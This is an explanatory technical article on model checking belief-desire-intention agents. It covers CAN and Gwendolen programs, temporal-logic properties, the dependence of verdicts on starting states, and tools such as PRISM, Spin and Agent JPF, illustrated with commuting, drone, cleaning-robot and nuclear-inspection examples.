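# Checking BDI agents before deployment by model checking from fixed starting states, and the limits of doing so

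## BDI agents and model checking

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses among prewritten plans as it runs, based on the facts it currently holds true. Developers have used the design in business, healthcare and engineering, and researchers use it to program drones and patrol robots. Because the agent chooses its plans during operation, a programmer cannot easily tell from the code everything it might do. Model checking is an automatic way to find out before deployment. A tool takes a model of the agent, a starting state and a required property, explores every execution the model allows from that state, and reports whether the property holds. How reliably the result applies to the deployed agent depends on what the model contains and which starting state was used.

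### Beliefs, plans and intentions

The architecture grew out of Bratman's (1987) philosophical account of intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for machines with limited computing time. For example, someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops considering alternatives and only works out how to get there. In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak, a small programming language built on these ideas. The Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), used in the examples below, extends AgentSpeak.

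A BDI agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures. The belief base is the set of facts the agent currently holds true, so "the agent believes it is at home" means only that the fact `at_home` is in that set. The set may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are represented as events, which are tasks or goals the agent has to respond to, and they come from outside or from the agent's own plans. The plan library is a fixed collection of plans written by the programmer. Each plan has a triggering event, a context condition (a test on beliefs that must hold before the agent may choose the plan) and a body of steps to carry out. An intention is a plan body that the agent has adopted and may have partly executed. Many of the steps are actions, each with its own precondition, a list of beliefs to delete and a list of beliefs to add.

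*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes how these parts work together in a cycle. Sensors deliver information about the surroundings, and a belief revision function reconciles it with what the agent already believes. From the updated beliefs and its current intentions, the agent generates options, filters out the unrealistic ones, and adopts the rest as intentions. It then acts, which changes the world and therefore what the sensors deliver next. In most BDI systems the agent does not compute new plans, so deliberation consists largely of choosing among existing ones.

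### One run of a commuting agent

Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani (2025), in *CAN-Verify*, print a complete CAN program that is short enough to follow by hand. Its one event is `travelling`, and the library holds three plans for that event:

- drive to work, if the agent believes `at_home` and `car_available`;
- take the bus, if it believes `at_home`, `car_not_available` and `no_bus_strike`;
- walk, if it believes `at_home`, `car_not_available` and `bus_strike`.

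Each plan body is a single action whose precondition repeats the plan's context condition. All three actions delete `at_home` and add `at_work`. The program has three alternative sets of starting beliefs, and the run below begins from `at_home` and `car_available`.

A configuration is the full state of the agent at one moment: its pending events, beliefs and intentions. The rules of CAN define which configurations may follow a given one. *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) sets out a version of the commute that takes six steps.

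1. The agent moves `travelling` from its pending events into its intentions.
2. It replaces the event with the set of relevant plans, which means every plan in the library for `travelling`. All three go in, because relevance does not depend on beliefs.
3. It selects an applicable plan, one whose context condition holds. Only driving qualifies. The intention now consists of `drive_to_work`, with the bus and walking plans behind it as backups.
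4. It executes the action. The precondition holds, so `at_home` leaves the belief base and `at_work` enters it. The belief `car_available` stays, since the action does not delete it.
5. The driving plan has no steps left, and the agent discards the backups.
6. The empty intention cannot advance any further, so the agent removes it. With no event pending and no intention left, the run is over.

The action succeeds because the program defines it as adding `at_work` to the agent's beliefs. None of these six steps involves a road or a car, so any conclusion that the agent reaches the office is only about what it will believe.

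The backups are not used in this run, and they could not have helped, because the conditions for the bus and for walking are both false as long as the agent believes `car_available`. Archibald and colleagues also describe an agent that does fall back on a second plan while arranging a conference trip. It believes that it owns a car, that the venue is within driving distance, that its budget covers a flight and that a flight is available. Both driving and flying are applicable, and the agent selects driving. The first action, starting the car, has the precondition that the car is functional. The belief base does not contain that fact, so the driving plan is stuck. Under CAN's recovery rule, the agent drops that plan and selects flying from the backups, which means booking a flight, getting on board and going to the venue. "Get on board" is itself an event, so the agent expands it in the same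 way into a plan for going to the airport and flying.

Published definitions of CAN differ on the timing of this recovery. In the original definition, the agent drops the failed plan in a separate step, and its beliefs may change before it picks a replacement. In the later one, which Archibald and colleagues adopt, the agent drops the failed plan and takes the first step with the backups in a single move. They think it is not obvious which definition is better in practice. The choice can still matter for model checking, because an agent that waits may select its next plan based on different beliefs.

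Plan bodies can also contain two constructs that neither traveller needs. Concurrency lets the agent interleave two programs, taking one step from either at a time. Both programs must succeed, and the whole construct fails as soon as either one fails. A declarative goal pairs a program with a success condition and a failure condition. The agent keeps trying the program until one of the conditions becomes true, even if the program finishes or gets stuck before then.

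### Transition systems, safety and liveness

Model checking dates from 1981, when Clarke and Emerson, and Queille and Sifakis, published the first papers on it. A model checker examines a transition system, which *An introduction to model checking* (Merz, 2008) defines as a tuple (*Q*, *I*, *E*, *δ*). *Q* is a set of states, *I* ⊆ *Q* is the set of starting states, *E* is a set of action labels, and *δ* ⊆ *Q* × *E* × *Q* is the relation that specifies which states can follow each state, and under which label. A path begins in a starting state and follows transitions forever. If a system would stop, the definition adds a transition from its last state to itself. A state is reachable if some path arrives at it.

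For a BDI agent, the states are configurations and the transitions are steps under the rules of the language. The commuter who has a car produces a system of seven configurations in a row. The last one loops back to itself, so the system has exactly one path.

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided the desirable properties of a program into safety and liveness. Merz describes safety as "nothing bad ever happens" and liveness as "something good happens eventually". For the commuter, a safety property is that it never believes it is at home and at work at the same time, and a liveness property is that it eventually believes it is at work.

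A run that reaches a bad state is enough to refute a safety property. Refuting a liveness property takes a whole path on which the good thing never happens, because after any finite stretch of a run it might still happen. For the commuter, that could be a path that reaches a configuration without `at_work` and stays there forever, as would happen if the commuter started with beliefs under which no plan applied.

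The simplest safety property to check is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. The algorithm keeps one set of states already found and another of states still to be explored. It takes a state from the second set, tests the condition, and adds any successors not found before. If the condition fails, the search stops and the tool can display the path to the state where it failed as a counterexample. If no unexplored states remain, the invariant holds. The search always ends if the number of states is finite.

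### Reading temporal formulas

The examples here express properties that involve time in computation tree logic, which combines a choice of paths with a claim about moments along them. A means "on all paths" and E means "on some path". G means "always", F means "eventually" (the present moment counts) and X means "in the next state". The table applies this notation to the commuter that starts at home with a car.

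| Formula | Read aloud | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A [F `at_work`] | On all paths, eventually the agent believes it is at work. | True |
| E [F `at_work`] | On some path, eventually the agent believes it is at work. | True |
| A [G ¬(`at_home` ∧ `at_work`)] | On all paths, it is always the case that the agent does not believe it is both at home and at work. | True |
| E [G `at_home`] | On some path, the agent always believes it is at home. | False |
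| A [X `at_work`] | On all paths, the agent believes it is at work in the next state. | False |

The last formula fails because the first step only turns the event into an intention; `at_work` arrives three steps later.

When the transition system has a single path, any property that holds on some path holds on all paths. Suppose the programmer adds a plan for cycling whose only condition is `at_home` and whose action adds the beliefs `at_work` and `tired`. Driving and cycling are now both applicable at the third step, and CAN's rules permit either, so the transition system branches. E [F `tired`] is true because the cycling branch reaches a state with that belief. A [F `tired`] is false, with the driving branch as the counterexample. A [F `at_work`] remains true because both branches end at the office.

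Operators can also be combined. One of the drones that Archibald and colleagues model has to patrol an area indefinitely, so there is no final state that it should eventually reach. They instead check A [G F *p*], where *p* means that the agent is pursuing its patrol goal, and find that the drone satisfies it. The formula means that on all paths, at every moment, the agent is pursuing the goal or will pursue it later.

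The "next" operator is needed to check whether the agent has succeeded at its task. CAN uses the same rule to remove finished intentions and stuck ones, so an empty set of intentions does not show that the agent succeeded. Archibald and colleagues therefore label successful completion and failure separately, then check that every path eventually reaches a state where the intention has completed successfully and the next state contains no intentions. The commuter meets this requirement between its fifth and sixth steps. However, their model divides a single agent step into several smaller ones, for instance to test a belief, so "next" refers to the next of these internal states, which may not be the next configuration in a trace like the one above. Their own success checks needed no adjustment for this.

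A simulation follows one run at a time, whereas a model checker covers every run that the model allows from its starting state. In *CAN-verify*, Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues (2023) reuse an example from the earlier work, a drone that samples dust and takes photographs concurrently. Saved photographs occupy the storage until the drone compresses them. If the drone reaches the step that sends back the dust data during that time, the step's precondition is false and the task fails. Other interleavings succeed, so a programmer who simulated a few runs could see only successes. In the version that Archibald and colleagues built, the transition system has 731 states and 879 transitions. The formula for success on all paths is false, and the formula for failure on some path is true. Xu and colleagues then made the drone finish the dust work before starting the photographs, and the checker found that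 the task succeeded on every path.

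## The starting state and what a verdict from it covers

A model checker needs one complete configuration of the agent to begin a search. Archibald and colleagues write it as ⟨*E*, *B*, Γ⟩, where *E* is the set of pending external events, *B* the beliefs and Γ the intentions. Γ is normally empty in a starting state because the agent has not yet adopted a plan. The commuter with a car, for example, starts from ⟨{`travelling`}, {`at_home`, `car_available`}, ∅⟩. The plan library is not part of the triple because it stays the same throughout a run, but it determines which steps are possible, so a different library can produce a different transition system from the same starting state.

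Nothing outside the agent can send it a new task during a run of this model, so Archibald and colleagues assume that all external events are present at the start. Their dust-and-photo drone starts with a single event. They also built a version in which the drone starts with two events, one for each job, and forms a separate intention for each. The starting beliefs are identical, but the number of states rises from 731 to 856. They could check for success only in the single-event version, because CAN intentions have no identifiers to show which of the two has finished.

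Some tools include more in the starting state. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes a checker that executes the agent's actual program. Each state combines the local states of all the agents with the state of their environment, and the checker evaluates temporal formulas over all runs from the program's initial state.

### What the verdict refers to

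A temporal formula is true or false at a particular state. *Computation Tree Logic* (Katoen, 2019) defines A and E over the paths that begin at that state. The verdict is the formula's value at the starting state, so it depends only on the states reachable from there and the transitions between them.

Suppose the commuting agent's bus action mistakenly deletes `at_home` without adding `at_work`. If the agent starts with a car, the bus plan is never applicable, so the checker would still find that on all paths the agent eventually believes it is at work. The verdict would be correct for that starting state, but the mistake would go unnoticed.

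CAN-Verify uses the model checker PRISM, which usually has to compute a property's value for every state of the model. By default, PRISM then reports only the value for the starting state, according to the *Syntax And Semantics* page of its manual. A user can add a filter to the query to check whether the property holds in all reachable states, but this covers only the states reachable from the chosen start.

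### The commuter with different starting beliefs

The program that Xu and colleagues print lists three sets of starting beliefs. The table adds a fourth, in which the commuter has no car and no information about a strike. In each case `travelling` is pending and the agent believes `at_home`.

| Other starting beliefs | Applicable plan | A [F `at_work`] |
|---|---|---|
| `car_available` | Drive | True |
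| `car_not_available`, `no_bus_strike` | Take the bus | True |
| `car_not_available`, `bus_strike` | Walk | True |
| `car_not_available` | None | False |

In the fourth case, the agent retrieves the three relevant plans as before but cannot select any of them. The bus plan requires the belief `no_bus_strike`, which does not follow from the absence of `bus_strike` in the belief base because the two are separate facts in the program. The intention is stuck, so the agent removes it, and the run ends after three steps with the agent still at home. CAN-Verify's static check looks for events without plans, so it would not flag this case, since `travelling` has three.

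A starting state can include or omit each belief atom and each event, so *n* atoms and *m* events give 2ⁿ × 2ᵐ possible starts, not counting those in which the agent has already begun an intention. Ten atoms and three events give 8,192 starts, and each additional atom doubles the number. The commuter has six atoms and one event, which give 128 starts.

Many of these make no sense, such as those in which the agent believes it is both at home and at work. In a more realistic set of starts, the agent is at home with `travelling` pending. It may believe that there is a car, believe that there is none, or have no belief about it, and the same three options apply to the strike, which gives nine starts. The agent gets to work from five of them, including the three that the program lists. It fails from the other four: the three in which it has no belief about the car, and the one in the last row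 of the table. A programmer who checked only the listed starts would miss these failures. Some methods cover many starts at once, but they have drawbacks.

### Choices the agent makes while running

Farrell, Ferrando and Xu (2025), in *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents*, point out that most current methods analyse BDI agents from fixed starting states before deployment, although the agents make decisions during operation. The check still covers those decisions as long as the model leaves them open, because the checker then explores each option as a separate branch.

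Another drone in Archibald and colleagues' work has to retrieve an object. Three of its plans take different flight paths but have the same context condition, that neither the sensors nor the engine has malfunctioned. All three are applicable at the start. The transition system, which has 644 states and 922 transitions, contains all of them, so nobody needs to know in advance which one the drone will select. Model checking showed that the drone completes the task on every path. A model that always took the first applicable plan would cover only one of the three routes.

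Farrell and colleagues want to know, for example, how likely the agent is to complete its task after it has selected a particular plan. The transition system already contains the branch for that plan, but the verdict applies to the moment before the agent selected it. Whether the verdict still holds after the selection depends on the property.

### Which verdicts still hold later in the run

Katoen gives a set of equivalences, known as expansion laws, that split a formula into a condition on the present state and a condition on its successors. Written in the notation used here, they are:

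- A [G *p*] ≡ *p* ∧ A [X A [G *p*]]
- A [F *p*] ≡ *p* ∨ A [X A [F *p*]]
- E [F *p*] ≡ *p* ∨ E [X E [F *p*]]
- E [G *p*] ≡ *p* ∧ E [X E [G *p*]]

If A [G *p*] is true at the start, both parts of the first law are true, so A [G *p*] is also true at every successor state. The same reasoning applies to their successors, and so on to every reachable configuration. A verdict that the agent is always safe on all paths therefore remains true for the rest of the run.

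For A [F *p*], the law requires only that *p* is true now or that A [F *p*] holds at every successor. If *p* is false at the start, A [F *p*] must therefore hold at every successor, and the same reasoning applies at each later state until *p* happens. After that, the law guarantees nothing about later states.

E [F *p*] is weaker. If *p* is false at the start, the law guarantees that the formula holds at at least one successor, but the agent may move to a different one.

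The commuter who can drive or cycle illustrates the difference. Without the bookkeeping steps, the commuter's transition system has five states, and the last state on each branch repeats forever.

```
                  ┌──> 2: driving selected ──> 4: at work
1: at home ───────┤
                  └──> 3: cycling selected ──> 5: at work, tired
```

| State | A [G ¬(`at_home` ∧ `at_work`)] | A [F `at_work`] | E [F `tired`] | A [G ¬`tired`] |
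|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | False |
| 2 | True | True | False | True |
| 3 | True | True | True | False |
| 4 | True | True | False | True |
| 5 | True | True | True | False |

At state 1 the agent can still end up tired, but not once it has selected driving. The last column shows that a false verdict can change too. The requirement that the agent never becomes tired is false at the start, with the cycling branch as the counterexample, but an agent in state 2 has already passed that branch and will meet the requirement on every remaining path.

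In this example, A [F `at_work`] is true in every state only because the agent stays at work. If the plan body instead had the agent drive to work and then home again, the transition system would have four states, and the last one would repeat.

```
6: at home ──> 7: driving selected ──> 8: at work ──> 9: at home
```

A [F `at_work`] is true at states 6, 7 and 8 but false at state 9. By state 9 the agent has already been to work, so the original verdict was correct and the false value is not a failure. An observer has to know this history to interpret the value correctly.

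The same laws apply to false verdicts, because the negation of "always *p* on all paths" is "eventually not *p* on some path", and the negation of "eventually *p* on all paths" is "always not *p* on some path".

| Formula | If true at the start | If false at the start |
|---|---|---|
| A [G *p*] | Stays true | May become true |
| A [F *p*] | Stays true until *p* has happened, then may become false | May become true |
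| E [F *p*] | May become false | Stays false |
| E [G *p*] | May become false | Stays false until *p* has failed, then may become true |

The dust-and-photo drone shows that a failure possible from the starting state can be impossible from a later one. From the drone's starting state, success on all paths is false because of the clash over storage. In the version by Xu and colleagues, sending back the data requires free storage and leaves both memory and storage free. A drone that has completed this step either has not saved its photographs yet or has already compressed them. Every precondition in the rest of the photography plan will be met, so from this point the drone succeeds on all paths.

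The rule for "always" extends to more complicated properties. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) calls a property stable if every suffix of something that has the property also has it. A run with a stable property therefore keeps it when the beginning of the run is cut off. If all runs from the start have a stable property, so do all runs from any configuration reachable from the start, because each of these later runs is a suffix of a run from the start. The patrol drone's requirement, A [G F *p*], is of this type because a run on which the drone keeps returning to its goal still does so after its first hundred steps are removed. The verdict that the drone never permanently abandons its patrol therefore applies throughout the mission.

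Where the table has "may", the analyst needs a new verdict from the current configuration. Farrell and colleagues note that someone could update the starting state by hand and repeat the check, but they consider this inefficient and error-prone. One likely error is to copy the agent's beliefs but leave out its intentions. For example, once the conference traveller has given up on driving and booked a flight, it intends to board and go to the venue. If the analyst enters only its beliefs and posts the travel event again, the model describes an agent that has not yet chosen between driving and flying, and that may book a second flight.

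### One start, several starts and every start

Xu and colleagues' 2023 paper models a robot that cleans and inspects a two-storey building. It starts on the first floor, which is dirty and uninspected, while the second floor is clean and inspected. The checker found that the patrol always succeeds. Xu and colleagues then added a second belief base that places the robot on the second floor, and the patrol succeeded again. CAN-Verify runs once for each belief base and gives a separate result each time.

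The second run is presented as a stronger guarantee of successful cleaning, wherever the robot is at first. It covers both locations, but with only one combination of dirt and inspection. Two locations and two yes-or-no facts about each floor make 32 possible starts, and the list contains two of them. In another, both floors have been inspected but the first is still dirty. The patrol goal succeeds as soon as the robot believes that both floors are inspected, so the robot finishes immediately and never cleans the first floor. The built-in check for success would return true even though a check that the first floor is eventually clean would return false.

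A user can also give the model checker a set of starting states. PRISM accepts a condition on the model's variables and treats every state that satisfies it as a starting state. In the manual's example, with variables *x* and *y*, the condition *x* = 0 gives three starting states and *x* + *y* = 1 gives two. The result is true only if the property holds from all of them. For a probability, PRISM returns the range of values across the starting states.

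As Katoen points out, a false result for a set of starts does not mean that the negated formula is true, because the original formula may hold from some starts and fail from others. If the four starts in the commuter table form one set, A [F `at_work`] is false because of the fourth, and its negation is also false because of the other three. A separate result for each start would show which one fails.

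A proof can cover multiple starting states without exploring the runs from each one. For a safety property, one method is to find a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no transition leaves. Every state reachable from the starting states is then in the set, so the system is safe if the set contains no unsafe state, as Mitra explains in lecture slides.

This works for the requirement that the commuter never believes it is at home and at work at the same time. No transition leaves the set of configurations in which at least one of the two beliefs is absent, because each of the three actions deletes `at_home` as it adds `at_work`, and no other step changes the agent's beliefs. The requirement therefore holds from the 48 of the 64 possible belief bases that lack at least one of the two beliefs, even if the agent starts partway through an intention, provided that the intention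 uses only these actions. The other 16 contain both beliefs and violate the requirement from the start.

"Eventually at work" needs a different argument, one showing that the commuter makes progress, because a commuter who stays at home forever also never leaves that set. If `travelling` is pending and the commuter is at home, it can select a plan when it believes `car_available`, or when it believes `car_not_available` and has either belief about the strike. The precondition of the selected plan's action repeats the plan's context condition, so it is true and the commuter gets to work. Otherwise, no plan applies and the commuter stays at home.

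### When the agent is outside the model

These rules apply to a deployed agent only while the model contains its actual configuration. In the model used so far, only the agent's own actions change its beliefs. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues describe such a check as covering all of an agent's behaviours in one environment, and they extend the model to include changes from outside. Farrell and colleagues' method for analysing a running agent includes matching observed data, such as system logs, to a path in the model.

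Suppose the commuter starts without a car and believes there is no bus strike. A strike begins after it has retrieved the three relevant plans but before it selects one, and the agent replaces `no_bus_strike` with `bus_strike`. This configuration is not reachable from the start the programmer checked, but it is reachable from the third start in the table, where the agent believed in the strike from the beginning. If the programmer checked that start too, its verdict applies. Because the agent has not arrived yet, it will still get to work on all paths.

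If the strike begins after the agent has selected the bus, the resulting configuration is not in the transition system of any of the four starting states. The bus action's precondition is now false, so the agent falls back on walking, which is among its backups. It gets to work, but none of the four verdicts established this. If the agent instead loses the belief `no_bus_strike` at that point without gaining `bus_strike`, walking is not applicable either, and the agent stays at home.

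## Checking the agent's own program

CAN-Verify and the drone studies check a model built from the published rules of the agent's language. In program model checking, the checker instead executes the agent's program itself and explores every possible execution. Researchers first translated agent programs into languages that existing checkers accepted, and later ran a whole agent interpreter inside a checker for Java programs.

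### Translating AgentSpeak for Spin and Java PathFinder

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues describe two automatic translations of AgentSpeak. One, from 2003, produces Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. The other produces Java for Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker that runs compiled Java programs.

An ordinary AgentSpeak program can keep adding beliefs and events, so an exhaustive search of it might never end. Bordini and colleagues therefore defined a finite version of the language, AgentSpeak(F). The translator to Promela needs a maximum for everything that can grow during a run: beliefs, pending events, plan instances in progress, actions waiting for the environment, and unread messages. It also needs limits on the size of individual facts and plans. If a run exceeds a limit, an assertion fails and verification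 stops, so a limit that is too low produces an error rather than a verdict about a truncated agent.

AgentSpeak(F) also lacks some features of the full language. The arguments of a fact may be constants or variables but not structured terms, so a programmer can write `in(box, room1)` but not `in(box, room(floor1, 3))`. A plan cannot post a goal that contains a variable without a value. AgentSpeak goals normally return results through such variables, so the programmer has to store the result as a belief instead and look it up afterwards.

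The Promela version reproduces the AgentSpeak interpreter. Each agent repeatedly reads a message, updates its beliefs from what it perceives, picks an event and a plan for it, and carries out one step of an intention. Spin treats each of these four stages as indivisible and explores every order in which several agents can carry them out. The programmer writes the environment by hand. The Java translation follows the same design but needs few of the Promela version's size limits, because Java's data structures can grow as the program runs, though the programmer still has to keep them small enough to search.

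### Two cleaning robots

In one case study, two robots clear garbage from a five-by-five grid. Robot `r1` searches the grid, carries any garbage it finds to robot `r2`, and returns to where it left off. `r2` stands at an incinerator and burns the garbage `r1` brings. The model places two pieces of garbage at random. `r1`'s arm may fail to pick up a piece, but the third attempt always succeeds.

Bordini and colleagues checked six properties and found that one was false, although it had seemed correct to them. The property was that whenever `r1` believes there is garbage at its location, there will eventually be garbage at the location of `r2`. Suppose `r1` delivers the last piece and `r2` burns it before `r1` leaves. Until `r1` next updates its beliefs, it still believes there is garbage at its location, but no garbage will ever reach `r2` again. The error was in the property, which did not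 allow for outdated beliefs.

They also describe an earlier version of the program in which the plan for dealing with garbage had no context condition, so `r1` reacted to a second piece while still delivering the first. Model checking exposed this fault because it covered the layouts in which a second piece lies on the robot's route. In the corrected program, the plan applies only while `r1` is searching.

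The table shows the computing resources used to check one of the true properties, that `r1` eventually intends to continue its search while believing that it is already searching.

| Position of the garbage | Spin | JPF |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 333,413 states, 66 seconds | 236,946 states, 18 hours 49 minutes |
| Fixed at two squares | 5.25 seconds | 76.63 seconds |

Placing the garbage at random lets a single check cover many starting situations. The model leaves the positions open at the start, and the checker explores each possibility. With fixed positions, the result applies to only one layout. JPF took nearly 900 times as long to cover all the layouts as to cover one.

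### Running the interpreter inside the checker

A translation of this kind works for one agent language, and building another for each new language would be slow and error-prone. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents a more general framework, MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages). Its Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a set of Java classes for building interpreters for BDI languages, and its Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends JPF to check the agents running in those interpreters. The BDI language Gwendolen came out of early design work on the AIL. Dennis and colleagues also built interpreters for two existing languages, one in about a week and the other in about two weeks.

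JPF is a Java virtual machine, a program that executes compiled Java code. Unlike an ordinary one, it can save the state of a run and return to it later.

1. The framework reads the agent's source code and builds the Java objects that hold its beliefs, goals and plans.
2. It negates the required property and turns the negation into an automaton, a small state machine that accepts exactly those runs that violate the property.
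3. JPF runs the interpreter through one full reasoning cycle of an agent. The framework then advances the automaton according to what the agent now believes, intends and so on.
4. Wherever the run could continue in more than one way, JPF saves the state and tries one option. These choice points come from random choices in the environment and from the order in which the agents and the environment take turns.
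5. If the run enters a loop that the automaton accepts, the property is false, and the tool reports the steps that led there.
6. If the automaton can no longer accept the run, or JPF recognises a state that it has already explored, it goes back to the latest choice point with an untried option. When no untried options remain, the property is true.

For example, when a cleaning robot tries to pick up garbage, the environment randomly determines whether the arm succeeds. JPF may first make the arm succeed and follow that run as far as it goes. It then returns to that point and makes the arm fail. The second attempt can also succeed or fail, and the third is assumed to succeed, so one piece of garbage produces three branches. Choosing a plan adds no branches, because by default the interpreter takes the first applicable plan on its list.

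The framework tests the property only after complete reasoning cycles. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* that this greatly reduces the number of states, but that users must make sure their properties do not depend on changes within a cycle. If an agent acquired a forbidden belief and dropped it again in the same cycle, the check would miss it.

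They also compared the customised checker, AJPF, with plain JPF by checking that an agent tasked with picking up an object eventually does so. Plain JPF visited 11,080 states and took seven minutes, while AJPF visited 11 states and took four seconds. Most of the improvement came from treating longer stretches of the interpreter's code as indivisible, so that JPF no longer explored every possible interleaving of low-level Java instructions.

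### What a property can refer to

AJPF has five operators for describing the agents and their environment at one moment.

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B(*a*, *f*) | *f* follows from the beliefs of agent *a* |
| G(*a*, *f*) | *a* has the goal *f* |
| I(*a*, *f*) | *a* has the goal *f* and has selected a plan for it |
| A(*a*, *f*) | the last action that changed the environment was *f*, performed by *a* |
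| P(*f*) | *f* is true in the environment and open to perception |

Since G stands for a goal here, "always" is written as □ and "eventually" as ◇. The difference between B and P matters for requirements like the one that failed for the cleaning robots, which is written □(B(r1, garbage(r1)) → ◇P(garbage(r2))). The first half is about what `r1` believes, and the second half is about what is true in the modelled world.

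The temporal part of the language is linear temporal logic, which has no operators for "on all paths" or "on some path". Every formula is a claim about all runs from the program's initial state, so ◇B(commuter, at_work) corresponds to A [F `at_work`]. To find out whether some run leaves the commuter tired, a user can check whether □¬B(commuter, tired) fails. The language also has no "next" operator, so AJPF cannot express the success test that Archibald and colleagues used for their drones.

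### Where the starting state comes from

The initial state contains the beliefs and goals that the programmer gave each agent, together with the initial state of the environment. In Gwendolen, the file for the commuter with a car might begin like this:

```
GWENDOLEN
:name: commuter

:Initial Beliefs:
at_home
car_available

:Initial Goals:
at_work [achieve]

:Plans:
+!at_work [achieve] : {B at_home, B car_available} <-
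    drive, -at_home, +at_work;
```

The plans for the bus and walking would follow. If the programmer replaces `car_available` with `car_not_available`, the commuter starts with the beliefs in the last row of the earlier table of starting states, and ◇B(commuter, at_work) is false.

What a check covers can depend heavily on the agent's initial beliefs, as in an auction scenario that Dennis and colleagues verified. Several agents bid, and one of them tries to win by pooling its money with a partner, which it chooses based on its beliefs about which agents it can trust. These beliefs do not change during the auction, so a check from one set of them does not cover an agent that trusts someone else. In a more complicated version, the agent stops trusting a partner after their joint bid loses, and tries again with another agent it trusts. The check then covers the changes in trust that can follow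 from the initial beliefs.

### How long the checks take

Dennis and colleagues tested several properties of a simple task-sharing system in which a manager contacts other agents one after another and gives the task to the first that volunteers. The table shows three of these properties for a system with three agents bidding for one task, *g*.

| Formula | Meaning | States |
|---|---|---|
| ◇P(g) | Eventually *g* is true in the environment. | 106 |
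| ◇B(ag1, g) | Eventually `ag1` believes *g*. | 152 |
| □(G(ag2, g) → ◇A(ag2, g)) | Whenever `ag2` has the goal *g*, it eventually performs *g*. | 281 |

The program is the same in all three rows. The counts differ because the checker explores pairs of program and automaton states, and each property has its own automaton. The checker therefore has to execute the program again for each additional property.

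For their largest reported comparison, they translated the cleaning robots' AgentSpeak code directly into Gwendolen and checked the same property as in the earlier work, again with two pieces of garbage at random positions. AJPF explored 23,655 states in nine hours. JPF had explored about ten times as many states and taken twice as long on the Java translation, although JPF itself had changed between the two experiments.

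Spin took about a minute for the original translation, even though it explored 14 times as many states as AJPF. AJPF spent about 1.4 seconds on each state, while Spin explored about 5,000 states per second. AJPF is slower because a single transition can involve a full reasoning cycle of the interpreter, and JPF has to process all the Java instructions in that cycle. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system is slow and that larger scenarios would need a faster one.

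### Exploring the program once

In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster reduced the repeated work by dividing the check into two stages. In the first stage, the user chooses basic statements, such as B(commuter, at_work). AJPF then executes the program in every possible way and records a graph of the states, the transitions between them, and which of the chosen statements are true in each state. In the second stage, AJPF writes this graph in the input language of Spin or PRISM, and that checker evaluates the temporal property.

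Only the first stage executes the agent's code, which is the slow part. A user can later check another property on the saved graph, provided it uses only the recorded statements. The nine-hour exploration of the cleaning robots, for example, would produce a graph small enough for Spin to handle easily. PRISM can also check properties that AJPF cannot express, including whether a condition holds on at least one path and, if the exported transitions have probabilities, how likely an outcome is.

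The saved graph still depends on the starting state. If the programmer changes an initial belief, AJPF has to explore the program again, unless the new starting state is already in the graph. The same is true of a change to a plan or the environment. The second checker also works on an exported model instead of the program, so an error in the export could make the verdict wrong.

### How closely the checked program matches the deployed one

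The main advantage of program model checking is that nobody has to write a separate model of the agent and show that it matches the code. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, illustrate this with Gwendolen, noting that AJPF checks the program code that the agent will run in operation. The check happens beforehand, so it does not slow the agent down. The Autonomy and Verification research lab at the University of Manchester lists applications of AJPF to vehicle platoons, ethical choices by robots and, in 2024, agents that protect users' privacy.

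However, JPF executes one particular interpreter, so the verdict applies to the agent as that interpreter runs it. The interpreter may depart from the published definition of the language, and Dennis and colleagues did not prove that their interpreters are faithful. Their version of GOAL, one of the two existing languages, implements a variant of the published rules. They thought it would be manageable to prove the two versions equivalent, but did not attempt it.

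This is mostly a strength when the deployed agent will run on the same interpreter. If the interpreter mishandles a plan, the deployed agent will mishandle it too, and the checker will explore the faulty run. A check based on the published rules, like those of the CAN agents, would miss the error. But a developer who checks a GOAL program in AJPF and then deploys it on another GOAL platform can rely on the result only if the two interpreters behave alike in every respect that affects the property.

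Even with the same interpreter, a small part of the code that is checked differs from the code that runs in normal operation. The framework's repository, the MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl*, contains alternative versions of some methods, used only to make model checking faster. The check could miss an error in the ordinary version of one of these methods.

A larger difference usually lies in the environment. An agent that controls a robot cannot drive it around during a check, so the user replaces the real environment with a Java program that stands in for it. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, give an example from nuclear inspection. A conventional navigation system drives a small four-wheeled robot, and a Gwendolen agent stops it when it gets too close to an obstacle. The agent has a single plan:

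```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

In operation, a Java class reads the robot's laser scanner and gives the agent the belief `too_close` when something is less than five centimetres away. The same class carries out `stop_moving` by sending a stop signal. For the check, Benjumea and colleagues replaced this class with one that generates beliefs at random. They then used AJPF to verify that the agent satisfies □(B(agilex_agent, too_close) → ◇B(agilex_agent, stopped)), meaning that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

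The plan is the same in both settings, but the distance test and the stop signal belong to the class that Benjumea and colleagues replaced, so the verdict does not cover either. The plan also adds the belief `stopped` itself after issuing the command, so the property could hold even if the robot kept moving. The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express timing. The researchers therefore checked only that it stops eventually, and they name this as a limitation.

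The replacement class, as printed in the paper, sometimes generates `stopped` but never `too_close`, and the agent has no initial beliefs. If the complete class does the same, the agent never believes it is too close, its only plan never runs, and the property is true whatever the plan contains. Checking the formula □¬B(agilex_agent, too_close) as well could rule this out. It should be false, with a run that triggers the plan as the counterexample.

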